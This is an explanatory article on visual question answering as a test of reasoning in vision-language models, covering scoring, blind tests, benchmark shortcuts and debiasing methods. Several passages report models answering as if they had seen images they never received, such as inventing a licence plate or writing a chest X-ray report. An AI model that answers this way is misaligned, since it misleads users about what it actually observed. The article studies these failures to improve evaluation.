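# Visual question answering as a test of reasoning in vision-language models

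## What is visual question answering, and what can a right answer show?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image or video. Computer vision researchers took it up in the mid-2010s to measure how much a program understood about a picture beyond the names of the objects in it. Today they use it mostly to test whether vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and reply in text, can reason about physical events, causes and people.

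Suppose a photograph shows someone sitting alone at a table with two plates on it, and the question is "Is this person expecting company?" The question is an example from *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), which proposed the task in its open-ended form. The photograph, the question and the reference answer ("yes") make up one item, the unit of any VQA test. The reference answer, or ground truth, is the answer that the test counts as correct. People, a simulator or a rule may have set it.

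Suppose a photograph shows one person and two plates, and the question is whether the person is expecting a guest. To answer "yes" by the intended route, a model has to see the person and the plates, infer that somebody else is coming, which the picture does not show, and put the result in words. Testers can't observe the inference directly, and VQA appeals to them because it gives them an answer to mark. But a model that ignores the plates and tends to say yes would give the same answer.

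### How a vision-language model produces an answer

In a typical VLM, an image encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers that describes it. A small connecting module converts these lists into image tokens, which are in the form that a language model works with. In LLaVA, an open model, the image tokens go in front of the tokens for the words of the question. The language model processes all the tokens in the same way and writes its answer piece by piece. For video, the system samples frames, one or two per second in some well-known designs, so a quick event can fall between two frames. The companies that sell the largest models have not published their designs, which are probably similar. The language model has already learned a lot about tables and dinner guests from an enormous amount of text, and nothing in this design forces its answer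 to depend on the image tokens. That dependence is called grounding, and a tester has to check for it.

### Answer formats and how testers score them

Yes/no questions are the easiest to mark and the easiest to get right by luck. Random guessing would score 50%, the chance level. Always giving the more common answer often scores higher, because answers are seldom balanced. In Agrawal and colleagues' data, "yes" made up 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions about photographs, and a program that always replied "yes" scored 70.81% on those questions.

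In multiple choice, the model picks from a list containing the right answer and several wrong ones, called distractors. The score is the share of items it answers correctly, and with four options the chance level is 25%. The choice of distractors matters a lot. Agrawal and colleagues gave each question 18 options. They took the most common correct answer, some plausible wrong ones from people who answered without seeing the image, and the ten most popular answers in the whole dataset, then filled the remaining places with answers to random other questions. They included the popular answers because a program could otherwise have recognized a yes/no question just by seeing "yes" and "no" among the options.

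With free-form answers the model writes its own reply, and somebody must decide whether "off-white" counts when the reference answer is "white". Agrawal and colleagues collected answers from ten people for every question and scored a reply by this rule:

accuracy = the smaller of 1 and (number of people who gave that answer ÷ 3)

If five people wrote "white", three wrote "tan" and two wrote "off-white", the formula gives full marks to "white" and "tan" and two thirds of a mark to "off-white". The reply has to match a person's answer exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact matching was workable because 89.32% of the answers about photographs were a single word. The formula is generous where people disagree. A "yes" earns full marks if three people in ten said it, even if the other seven said "no", which helps to explain the 70.81% above. Current VLMs tend to reply in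 sentences, which exact matching cannot handle, so testers often use a language model, called a model judge, to compare the reply with the ground truth, though the judge also makes mistakes.

### From the Visual Turing Test to general-purpose models

Older benchmarks in computer vision measured whether a program could detect and locate objects. Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, thought this too shallow and proposed testing systems with questions. Software generates a chain of yes/no questions about one photograph. A human operator gives the correct answer to each or rejects it as ambiguous, and the system answers them one at a time. Brown University (2015), where some of the team worked, gave an example: is there a person in this region, is there anyone else there, and then "Are person1 and person2 talking?" The software picks each question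 so that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely given all the earlier questions and their correct answers, so a program gets no advantage from always answering "yes". This method made the questions stiff and formulaic. Geman and colleagues wrote that the test was "only about vision" and that the system did not need to understand ordinary language.

Mateusz Malinowski and Mario Fritz described the dataset DAQUAR in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge* (2014). It pairs photographs of indoor scenes with freely worded questions in ordinary language, and it is small, with 1,449 images. Kafle and Kanan's survey *Visual Question Answering* (2016) dates the first VQA dataset to 2014. In *Hard to Cheat* (2015), Malinowski and Fritz argued that answering questions about images was likely to be less prone to "cheating" than a traditional Turing test.

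The dataset that made the task popular followed within months. Agrawal and colleagues showed pictures to paid workers online, told them about a "smart robot" that could already name every object, the scene and people's expressions, and asked them to write questions that would stump the robot but that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer. This produced 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs, and another 150,000 about cartoon-like scenes. On the photographs, people scored 83.30% when they saw the image, 57.47% when they had only the question and a caption, and 40.81% when they had only the question. The image helped the programs of the day less. The best one scored 57.75%, and a version of it that never received the image scored 50.39%. On "How many" questions, the program scored 43.78% from the question alone and 40.33% with the picture added. Agrawal and colleagues noticed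 that the image failed to help on the question types that call for more reasoning.

When a model answered a free-form question about a photograph wrongly, it was hard to tell whether it had failed to see or failed to reason. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR*, the first large dataset meant to diagnose reasoning step by step. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was really responding to cues from the people around it. CLEVR's images are computer renderings of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. The objects are easy to recognise, and common sense doesn't help with the questions. Each question comes with a small program. For "How many red things are there?" the program takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Running it on the scene's description gives the correct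 answer, and its code shows exactly which steps the question requires. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) credits this design with much less ambiguity than questions about natural photographs have.

Some programs could name the colour or size of an object, but on questions about whether two objects matched in some attribute, every program scored about 50%, which is chance. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained programs on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then swapped the colours for the test. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the strongest program fell from 85% to 51%. It had learned which colours go with which shapes, and it relied on that instead of the colours in the image.

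CLEVR also has a subtler problem, which is that some questions can be answered correctly without all the intended steps. For example, a scene might contain two brown cubes when the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The intended steps are to find the cylinder, then the cube behind it, and report that cube's colour, but a program that skips the cylinder and reports the colour of either cube is also right. Johnson and colleagues therefore computed the shortest program that would still answer each question correctly. Accuracy was unrelated to a question's full length but fell steadily as this shortest program grew longer. Many long questions needed fewer steps than they appeared to, although CLEVR had been carefully designed to prevent such shortcuts.

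The VQA programs of 2015 and 2016 learned from one part of a dataset and were tested on another. General-purpose VLMs have also learned from many other sources. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a shift in benchmarks from narrow, controlled tasks to open-ended questions about anything, and they think the field has "lost control over what is being measured". They distinguish shortcuts that come from patterns in the test, such as one answer appearing too often, from shortcuts that come from knowledge a model gained in training. As an example of the second kind, they note that a model can answer "How tall is the refrigerator?" from what it knows about kitchen appliances. Balancing the answers in a test can reduce the first kind of shortcut, but it doesn't remove the model's prior knowledge.

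### What one right answer is worth

A right answer supports the claim that the model reasoned only as far as other routes would have failed. The idea has a standard mathematical form, the likelihood ratio, and Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply it to the outputs of AI systems, with claims that a model "can reason" as one of their cases. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence:

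odds after the answer = odds before × P(right | it reasoned) ÷ P(right | it did not)

If a model that reasons gets a certain kind of question right 90% of the time, and a model that uses a shortcut gets it right 70% of the time, one right answer multiplies the odds that a model reasons by 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3. Someone who started at 50% should move to about 56%. These accuracies are plausible, since a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81% on the yes/no questions of 2015, and people who could see the image scored 95.77%.

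The table keeps the reasoner at 90% and varies the rival.

| What the model does instead of reasoning | How often it is right | One right answer multiplies the odds by | From 50%, belief moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among 18 options | 5.6% | 16 | 94% |
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 3.6 | 78% |
| Guesses yes or no | 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| Uses a shortcut that often works | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
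| Uses a shortcut that works as well as reasoning | 90% | 1 | 50% |

How strongly a right answer supports the claim that a system has an ability depends almost entirely on how often systems without that ability also get it right. Kamitani and Shirakawa say this is because systems with the ability nearly always answer correctly, so their success rate varies little. A more fluent or confident answer doesn't strengthen the evidence.

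Weak items can add up to stronger evidence if they are independent of one another, but often they are not. Ten independent right answers, each worth 1.3, multiply to odds of about 12 to 1. If a test maker wrote the ten questions from one template, though, a shortcut that answers one will probably answer them all, and the later answers add very little to the first. Kamitani and Shirakawa make this point about any set of successes that share a model, a shortcut or a leak.

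The calculation needs an account of what "it did not reason" covers, and there is more than one candidate:

- The model guesses and is lucky.
- It gives the commonest answer to that type of question.
- It follows a language prior, an expectation about the answer that it draws from the words alone.
- It rules out distractors that sound wrong, whatever the image shows.
- It has met the item or a close copy in its training data, which researchers call contamination.
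- It links something visible to a likely answer (two plates, hence "company") without working anything out.
- It does some of the steps and skips the rest, as with the brown cubes.
- It gives a wrong or vague answer, and the grader lets it pass.

Some of these are hard to separate from reasoning, and where the line falls depends on how reasoning is defined. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define it strictly in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. Memorisation reproduces something the model has seen almost word for word. Comprehension relies on learned associations. For example, if Sammy wants to go where the people are, association is enough to pick "populated areas" from the options. Reasoning is a search through intermediate steps, in which the next step and when to stop both depend on what has been found so far. The researchers add that a problem can stop testing reasoning after enough practice.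 A model that has seen three maths problems of some type may need to reason to solve a fourth, but may solve the 10,001st through familiarity alone.

That definition suits competition mathematics better than photographs. A person who notices the second plate and concludes that a guest is coming has taken only one step, but it would be odd to deny that this is an inference. For tests about events, causes and people, a looser standard seems more useful, namely whether the model inferred something beyond what the image shows. But Nwadike and colleagues are right that a correct final answer cannot settle how the model got there. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of both the full solutions and the final answers to 455 olympiad problems. When OpenAI's model o1 had the right final answer,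 the whole solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for three other models it never was. Those models are old, and the 2026 paper finds on its own tests that the gap between correct answers and correct solutions shrinks for the best and largest models.

A fair marking scheme is enough to show that a model answered these 500 items correctly, but showing that it understands what people expect of one another takes much more. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the theory of psychological testing to machine learning and argues that the broader the conclusion someone draws from a score, the more conditions must hold and the more evidence they need.

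### Clever Hans, and why a wrong answer is weak evidence too

Clever Hans was a horse who performed in Germany in the early twentieth century. When he was asked for a sum, a date or the number of people present, he tapped out the answer with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed that he had taught the horse to think. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested the horse, and his report is still a model of how to test such a claim.

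In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes first varying whether the person questioning the horse Hans knew the answer. When Hans had to tap a number written on a card, 98% of his answers were right if the questioner had seen the card and 8% if nobody had. For sums, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so only Hans could know the total. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the experimenters knew the total. Pfungst then put large blinders on Hans, who was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. Questioners leaned forward slightly after asking their question, then unknowingly gave the cue, a tiny upward jerk of the head, when the taps reached the right number.

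A horse that can add and a horse that watches people's heads for cues will both do well when the questioner knows the answer. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, so a season of correct sums in front of a crowd was almost no evidence that the horse could add.

Cognitive scientists would say that Hans had the performance without the competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states behind an ability. Performance is what it does when called on to use them. A system can also have the knowledge but fail to show it in its behaviour. Babies drop their toys, yet when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, as though something were wrong. On Firestone's reading, they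 know that unsupported things fall but are too clumsy to show it when they handle objects.

A VLM can also fail a question for reasons other than poor reasoning. The image may reach the model at a resolution too low to show a detail the question depends on, such as a second plate. The model may also reason its way to the correct option but reply in a form that the marking software cannot read. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from text. On a test about another person's mistaken belief, a base model, which has not been further trained to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the required format even when the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations favour the right one. People who take such tests often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models often get none of these.

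With the figures used so far, a reasoner is wrong 10% of the time and a shortcut user 30%, so one wrong answer divides the odds by three. That calculation relies on the assumption that a model with the ability to reason nearly always shows it. Suppose instead that each of the three steps (seeing, inferring, putting it in words) succeeds 90% of the time, independently, and that a slip at any of them spoils the answer. The reasoner is then right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, about 73%, against 70% for the shortcut user. A right answer now multiplies the odds by 1.04 and a wrong one by 0.9, so both are weak evidence.

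Researchers can also examine a model's internal states with probes, small classifiers trained on those states to detect whether a given piece of information is there. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (2025) reports that, for two of the VLMs it tested, probes for basic properties such as colour, shape and number were almost perfectly accurate on many of the test sets and clearly beat a control. For an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they did only slightly better than the control, which suggests that the model had little of the information. A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

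Firestone's other remedy is to remove the obstacle and test again. A chimpanzee's throat might be all that keeps it from speaking, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made the failure much harder to blame on his throat. Pfungst had dealt with a similar problem when he tested the horse Hans in blinders. Hans wore them whether or not he could see the questioner, and he was right nearly every time the questioner was in view, so the nuisance of wearing blinders could not easily explain his failures.

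## How many questions can a model answer without seeing the image?

Testers of VLMs often run a blind test, in which the model gets the same questions with the image or video removed. Without that evidence, the model can't answer by the intended route and can only use shortcuts. Pfungst did the opposite with the horse Hans, using blinders to remove the shortcut he suspected Hans of using. A high blind score shows that a model can answer those questions correctly without seeing anything, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one.

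### Early blind tests and balanced pairs

Researchers have tested models without the image since the task began. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2015 study, the best model lost only about seven points when it answered without the photograph. Brown and colleagues describe a 2016 finding that, on the multiple-choice dataset Visual7W, models given only the question and candidate answers did about as well as models that also saw the image.

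Language priors explain much of this. If most "How many" questions in a dataset have the answer "2", a model trained on it will learn to answer "2" and will earn marks on a test with the same pattern. Yash Goyal and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in VQA v2 (2017), a revision of the 2015 dataset, by pairing each question with a complementary image that leads to a different answer. For example, "Is this person expecting company?" could appear with a photograph of one diner and two plates, where the answer is "yes", and with a similar photograph showing one plate, where the answer is "no". A model that ignores the image must give the same answer both times, so it can't get more than half of the questions right if every question is paired this way.

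A year later another team, which included Aishwarya Agrawal, kept the same questions but split the dataset differently. In VQA-CP, the usual answers to a type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that relies on answer patterns from training scores lower. This is effective against a model that learned its priors from the training set, but a modern VLM gets most of its priors from an enormous amount of other text, and re-splitting one dataset does little to counter those.

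Later tests often exclude questions that language models answered correctly without the image. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of a large set of university-level questions with figures called MMMU, began with this kind of filtering. So did MMStar, which mixes questions from many older tests. But this removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer, and newer, stronger models may be able to answer some of the rest without the image.

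### Answers about images that do not exist

In 2026 a team at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds, circuit diagrams, paintings and licence plates. The researchers gave leading models of late 2025 only the text of each question, with no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of replies did neither, a share called the mirage rate.

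The replies were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a licence plate number, "BYR 3342", and said the plate was from Texas. It also reported ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked which celestial object an image showed, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. GPT-5 wrote a formal chest X-ray report with no abnormal findings. The researchers call such replies mirages because the model responds as if it had an image that it does not have. A mirage may turn out to be correct, whereas hallucination usually means that a model gets something wrong about an image it has.

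The mirage rate is a fairly blunt measure. The judge looked for an admission or a hedge, so a one-word answer with neither counts as a mirage, just as an invented radiology report does. The rate also depends on the prompt. Testers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this tends to raise accuracy when there is an image. In the Stanford experiment, this instruction raised the mirage rate of all but one of the models that used extended reasoning. Telling a model that the message had one attachment also raised the rate.

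Models also give mirage answers when they receive the wrong image. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 samples that included blank and unrelated images, and found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. A likely cause, as *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues, is that training rewards models for answering questions about matching images but never covers what to do when the image is blank or wrong. Extra training on such cases cut mirage rates from 45.0–88.2%, depending on the model, to 2.9–18.1%. Most of the remaining mirage answers involved wrong images from the right field, such as another patient's scan. The models also began to decline some questions with valid images.

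### The mirage score

These habits matter for testing because a model that never stops to ask for the image will collect marks without it. The Stanford team ran four models on six benchmarks twice, once normally and once with the same prompts but no images, which they call mirage mode. They then calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without the images ÷ accuracy with them

Mirage scores, which divide a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, averaged around 70–80%. On MicroVQA, a test of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, calculated from the team's published counts, was therefore 71%.

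The researchers write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA don't quite fit this. It got 335 questions right (32.1%) without the images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

The bigger problem is that lucky guesses raise the mirage score. The table below shows hypothetical models that can only guess at random without the image.

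| Format | Right without the image, by guessing | Right with the image | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 95% | 53% |
| Yes/no | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| Five options | 20% | 95% | 21% |
| Five options | 20% | 65% | 31% |

On yes/no questions, a mediocre model that depends entirely on the image gets a mirage score of 77%, which is in the range the Stanford team found alarming. Even a perfect model would get 50%. One of the team's six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans, so an average that includes it will overstate how well the models can answer without images.

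Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, use a measure that takes the luck out. They subtract the chance level c from both accuracies before dividing:

blind retention = (accuracy without the image − c) ÷ (accuracy with the image − c)

With this correction, every guesser in the table scores zero. For one small VLM, the correction lowered the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and from 0.85 to 0.66 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams. The image therefore mattered much more on BLINK.

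The correction lowers GPT-5.1's figure on MicroVQA, where c is 20%, from 71% to 57%. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option questions for medical experts, it lowers the figure from 67% to 52%. The Stanford finding still holds, but in a weaker form. On these two tests, the model keeps more than half of its above-chance accuracy without the images.

### Guessing openly and guessing without knowing it

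The Stanford team also compared two ways of running a blind test. In mirage mode, the prompt does not mention that the image is missing. In guess mode, it says that the image has been removed and asks for a best guess with a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks tested. Across the 30 academic subjects in MMMU-Pro, scores were higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for five, and tied for two.

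The researchers think that a model in mirage mode uses patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it is told the image is missing and asked to guess. If so, testers who announce that the image is missing will underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it. This seems plausible, but the experiment tested only one model, and only the guess-mode prompt asked for a written reason. A model told that the image is missing may also hedge or choose more cautiously, which would lower its score even if there were no hidden patterns. Either way, testers should at least run the blind test with the ordinary prompt, since that prompt produces the ordinary score.

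Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. The name could help the model recall the test or recognise the style of its answers, since it shouldn't help the model reason about a picture it doesn't have.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

The Stanford team's remedy is a filter called B-Clean. It runs each model being compared on the whole benchmark in mirage mode, deletes every question that at least one of them answered correctly, and compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only language model on the deleted questions, plus the benchmark's training set if there is one, and deletes any remaining questions that model can answer.

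The team applied the basic version to three benchmarks. The table gives accuracy with images, before and after the filter.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

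B-Clean deleted 74% to 77% of the questions, and the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. These percentages don't show how many questions need no image, because the filter also deletes questions that models guess correctly. If three models guessed at random, independently of one another, on five-option questions, all three would miss a given question with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Only those questions survive the filter, so B-Clean would delete 49% of a test even if every question required the image.

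The real models did better than random guessers. If the text of certain MicroVQA questions gave the answer away, all three models should have succeeded on roughly the same questions, and the filter would have deleted not much more than the 45% that the best of them got right. If their successes had been independent, it would have deleted 79%. It deleted 77%, so most of the deleted questions are probably ones that one model or another happened to get right, rather than ones that any capable reader could answer from the text. The models overlapped more on MedXpertQA-MM, where the filter deleted 74% of the questions, compared with the 82% expected from independent successes.

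Scores after filtering also need careful interpretation. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly from the text alone, so a model that keeps its text-only answers after seeing the images would get all of them wrong. On the 802 deleted questions, GPT-5.1's score with images works out to about 75%. The contrast suggests that on MicroVQA the model often keeps the answer the text suggested, though any filter that removes a model's lucky guesses would produce some of this contrast.

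On MMMU-Pro, all three models failed the remaining 428 questions without the images but got 67% to 73% of them right with the images. This is strong evidence that they used the images, whereas the same filter gave evidence of heavy dependence on text in the other test.

The Stanford researchers don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid, and they present their account of what happens inside the models as a hypothesis. They also note that B-Clean depends on which models go into it, so its scores can only be used to compare those models with one another, and that a high deletion rate does not by itself mean a benchmark is bad.

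### Training on the test set

The Stanford team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters and no image input, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large collection of four-option questions about chest X-rays, after removing all the images. On held-out ReXVQA questions, the fine-tuned model beat human radiologists and all the frontier VLMs in the comparison. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

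The small model had learned the patterns linking ReXVQA's questions to their answers, not how to diagnose patients it couldn't see. The frontier models and the radiologists had no such practice. The result is therefore mainly evidence about the test, whose question text contains enough regularities for a model to outscore specialists without seeing the images. A VLM trained on similar questions could use those regularities too.

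An ordinary blind test would miss this, because it measures only what a model can already do. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure what a model could learn from the test's own text. It works like this:

1. Take only the text of the benchmark, meaning the questions and answer options, and divide the questions at random into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Fine-tune a language model on four of the folds, including the correct answers.
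3. Let the fine-tuned model answer the questions in the fifth fold, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each fold has had its turn, so that every question has a score from a model that never trained on it.

This is cross-validation, a standard technique in statistics. Each question x gets a bias score, s(x). For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and for a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer came. The benchmark's overall score is the average of s(x) over all questions. Brown and colleagues then subtract the score the same language model got before fine-tuning, to measure what it learned from the other folds.

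They used Qwen2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. The last column gives the blind accuracy of GPT-4o, a much stronger model that they scored slightly differently. The gains were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before | Qwen2-7B after | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space, from videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
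| CV-Bench (basic vision) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMStar (filtered to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

MMMU is nearly the opposite of VSI-Bench. Training on the other folds barely helped Qwen2-7B on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the figures. GPT-4o's correct answers must come mostly from what it learned before the test, such as facts about chemistry or art history. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that giving a VLM a larger language model raised its blind score on MMMU by more than the images added to its score.

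On VSI-Bench, the blind score stayed flat as the language model grew, since a model can't use general knowledge to work out how many chairs are in a particular room. But the answers follow patterns that a model can learn. The answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". Objects of the same kind tend to be similar in size, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's length without the video by giving the average, about 90 centimetres. CV-Bench has similar patterns. In its questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one.

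A VLM can learn these patterns without access to the test. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about different rooms, then fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on them. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so the gain is weak evidence of better spatial reasoning.

Training on the other folds raised Qwen2-7B's blind score by 5.4 points on MMStar and by 13.6 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Without that training, both benchmarks would have passed the blind test, because the model scored 24.2 and 25.5, which are close to chance.

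### Pruning a benchmark

A test maker can use the bias scores to decide which questions to rewrite or drop. Brown and colleagues propose an automatic procedure, Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until it has removed a set number of questions or no remaining question scores above a threshold. The scores have to be recalculated because removing questions changes the patterns. Once enough questions with the answer "2" are gone, another number may become the best guess.

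VSI-Bench-Debiased is a version of VSI-Bench pruned by hand, with separate rules for each type of question, that drops 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. On this version, the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two, which is what the video contributes, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

Any pruning changes scores somewhat, so Brown and colleagues compared theirs with removing the same number of questions at random. Random removal left the gap at 12.4, while the automatic procedure, run separately within each type of question, gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7. On MMMU, where there was little to learn from the test's text, removing the 100 most suspicious questions had no more effect than random removal. B-Clean has no such comparison to separate the filter's effect from chance, so the Stress-Test's results are easier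 to interpret.

The Stress-Test and the pruning based on it have weaknesses. After pruning, the gap between scores with and without the image grew a lot for only two of the seven models that Brown and colleagues tried, the two that had the highest blind scores before pruning. Pruning also changed the mixture of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Which questions are pruned also depends on the tool. Brown and colleagues built a second, simpler version of the Stress-Test from hand-made features, and the two versions together flagged 1,132 questions but agreed on only 68, although they ranked the questions by different scores. A small gain on the Stress-Test, like the one on MMMU, does not prove that a benchmark has no patterns to learn, because a stronger language model might find more. Brown and colleagues did not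 run the Stress-Test again on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so nobody knows which new patterns the pruning created.

### Videos and their questions

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on three video benchmarks, giving them only the questions and answer options. Answering without the video should be harder than answering without an image, because a question can be about what happens over several minutes. The table shows the results for four of the models.

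| Model, without the video | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40–60% of the questions from text alone, but these shares include lucky guesses. If a model can answer some questions from text and guesses at random on the others, the share it can answer is (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). On VideoMME, this gives 29% for GPT-4o and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's corrected share is 57% on VideoMMMU and 54% on MMVU, so the 40–60% estimate is about right for the strongest model and too high for some weaker ones.

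VideoMME excludes questions that a leading model could answer without the video when the benchmark was built, but newer models can answer some of the remaining questions without it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, larger and newer models were better at answering without the video, while the accuracy they gained from seeing it often stayed flat or shrank. A benchmark score can therefore rise from year to year with little or no improvement in how well models use the video.

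The researchers sorted the questions that models could answer blind into four kinds. In the first, the wording gives away the answer: after somebody decorates a cookie, it "becomes more colorful". In the second, world knowledge is enough, since a person climbing down a cliff usually relies on a rope. In the third, the wrong options are absurd, such as a cook pouring oil into the sink, onto the floor or onto the counter instead of into the wok. In the fourth, the model imagines a typical scene that happens to match the video, such as a cat grooming itself. A test maker can fix the cookie question by rewording it and the oil question by writing better distractors. The rope and cat questions need videos in which something less typical happens.

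Such questions also affect training. Zhang and colleagues found that 30.9% of the examples in a popular video training set could be answered from the text alone. A model they trained only on the rest scored up to 6.2 points higher on the benchmarks than one trained on the full set.

Ye and colleagues trained VLMs on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey canvas. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by 23.8 points when trained with real diagrams and by 12.5 points when trained with grey canvases. A larger model trained with grey canvases achieved 78% of the gain from real diagrams. All these models had the real diagrams during the final test. When tested without them, no model improved by more than 5 points. The models needed the images to show the improvement, but much of it had not come from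 learning to see. It seems to have come partly from getting better at reading off a value once something marks where to look. The usual check, a blind test after training, would not have revealed that models could improve this much without training images.

### Diagrams with no diagram, and pictures with the object cut out

Models may answer questions about diagrams using facts they already know. For *CHIMERA*, Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia and wrote four kinds of question about each, from naming an element to drawing a conclusion. They tested 15 open VLMs for three shortcuts, and the quality of the evidence varies widely among the three.

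Their most direct test replaced the diagram with a blank image and used the simplest kind of question, such as which colour stands for a television channel in a chart. Guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time, but some models did almost as well as with the diagram. Chi and colleagues put the size of this effect at about 15%. In one reply, a 90-billion-parameter Llama model wrote that it didn't have the chart's key, reasoned that the channel would probably have a distinctive colour, and correctly picked teal. Larger models in the Qwen family relied on such cues less than small ones.

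The finding is more striking because the researchers had already discarded any diagram whose naming question Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer twice without the image. Human reviewers had also checked whether the questions for a sample of 300 diagrams needed the image. The strictest reviewer judged that they did for 78.7% of the diagrams, and the most lenient for 100%. Neither a single model nor a human reader can reliably predict which questions other models will answer without the image.

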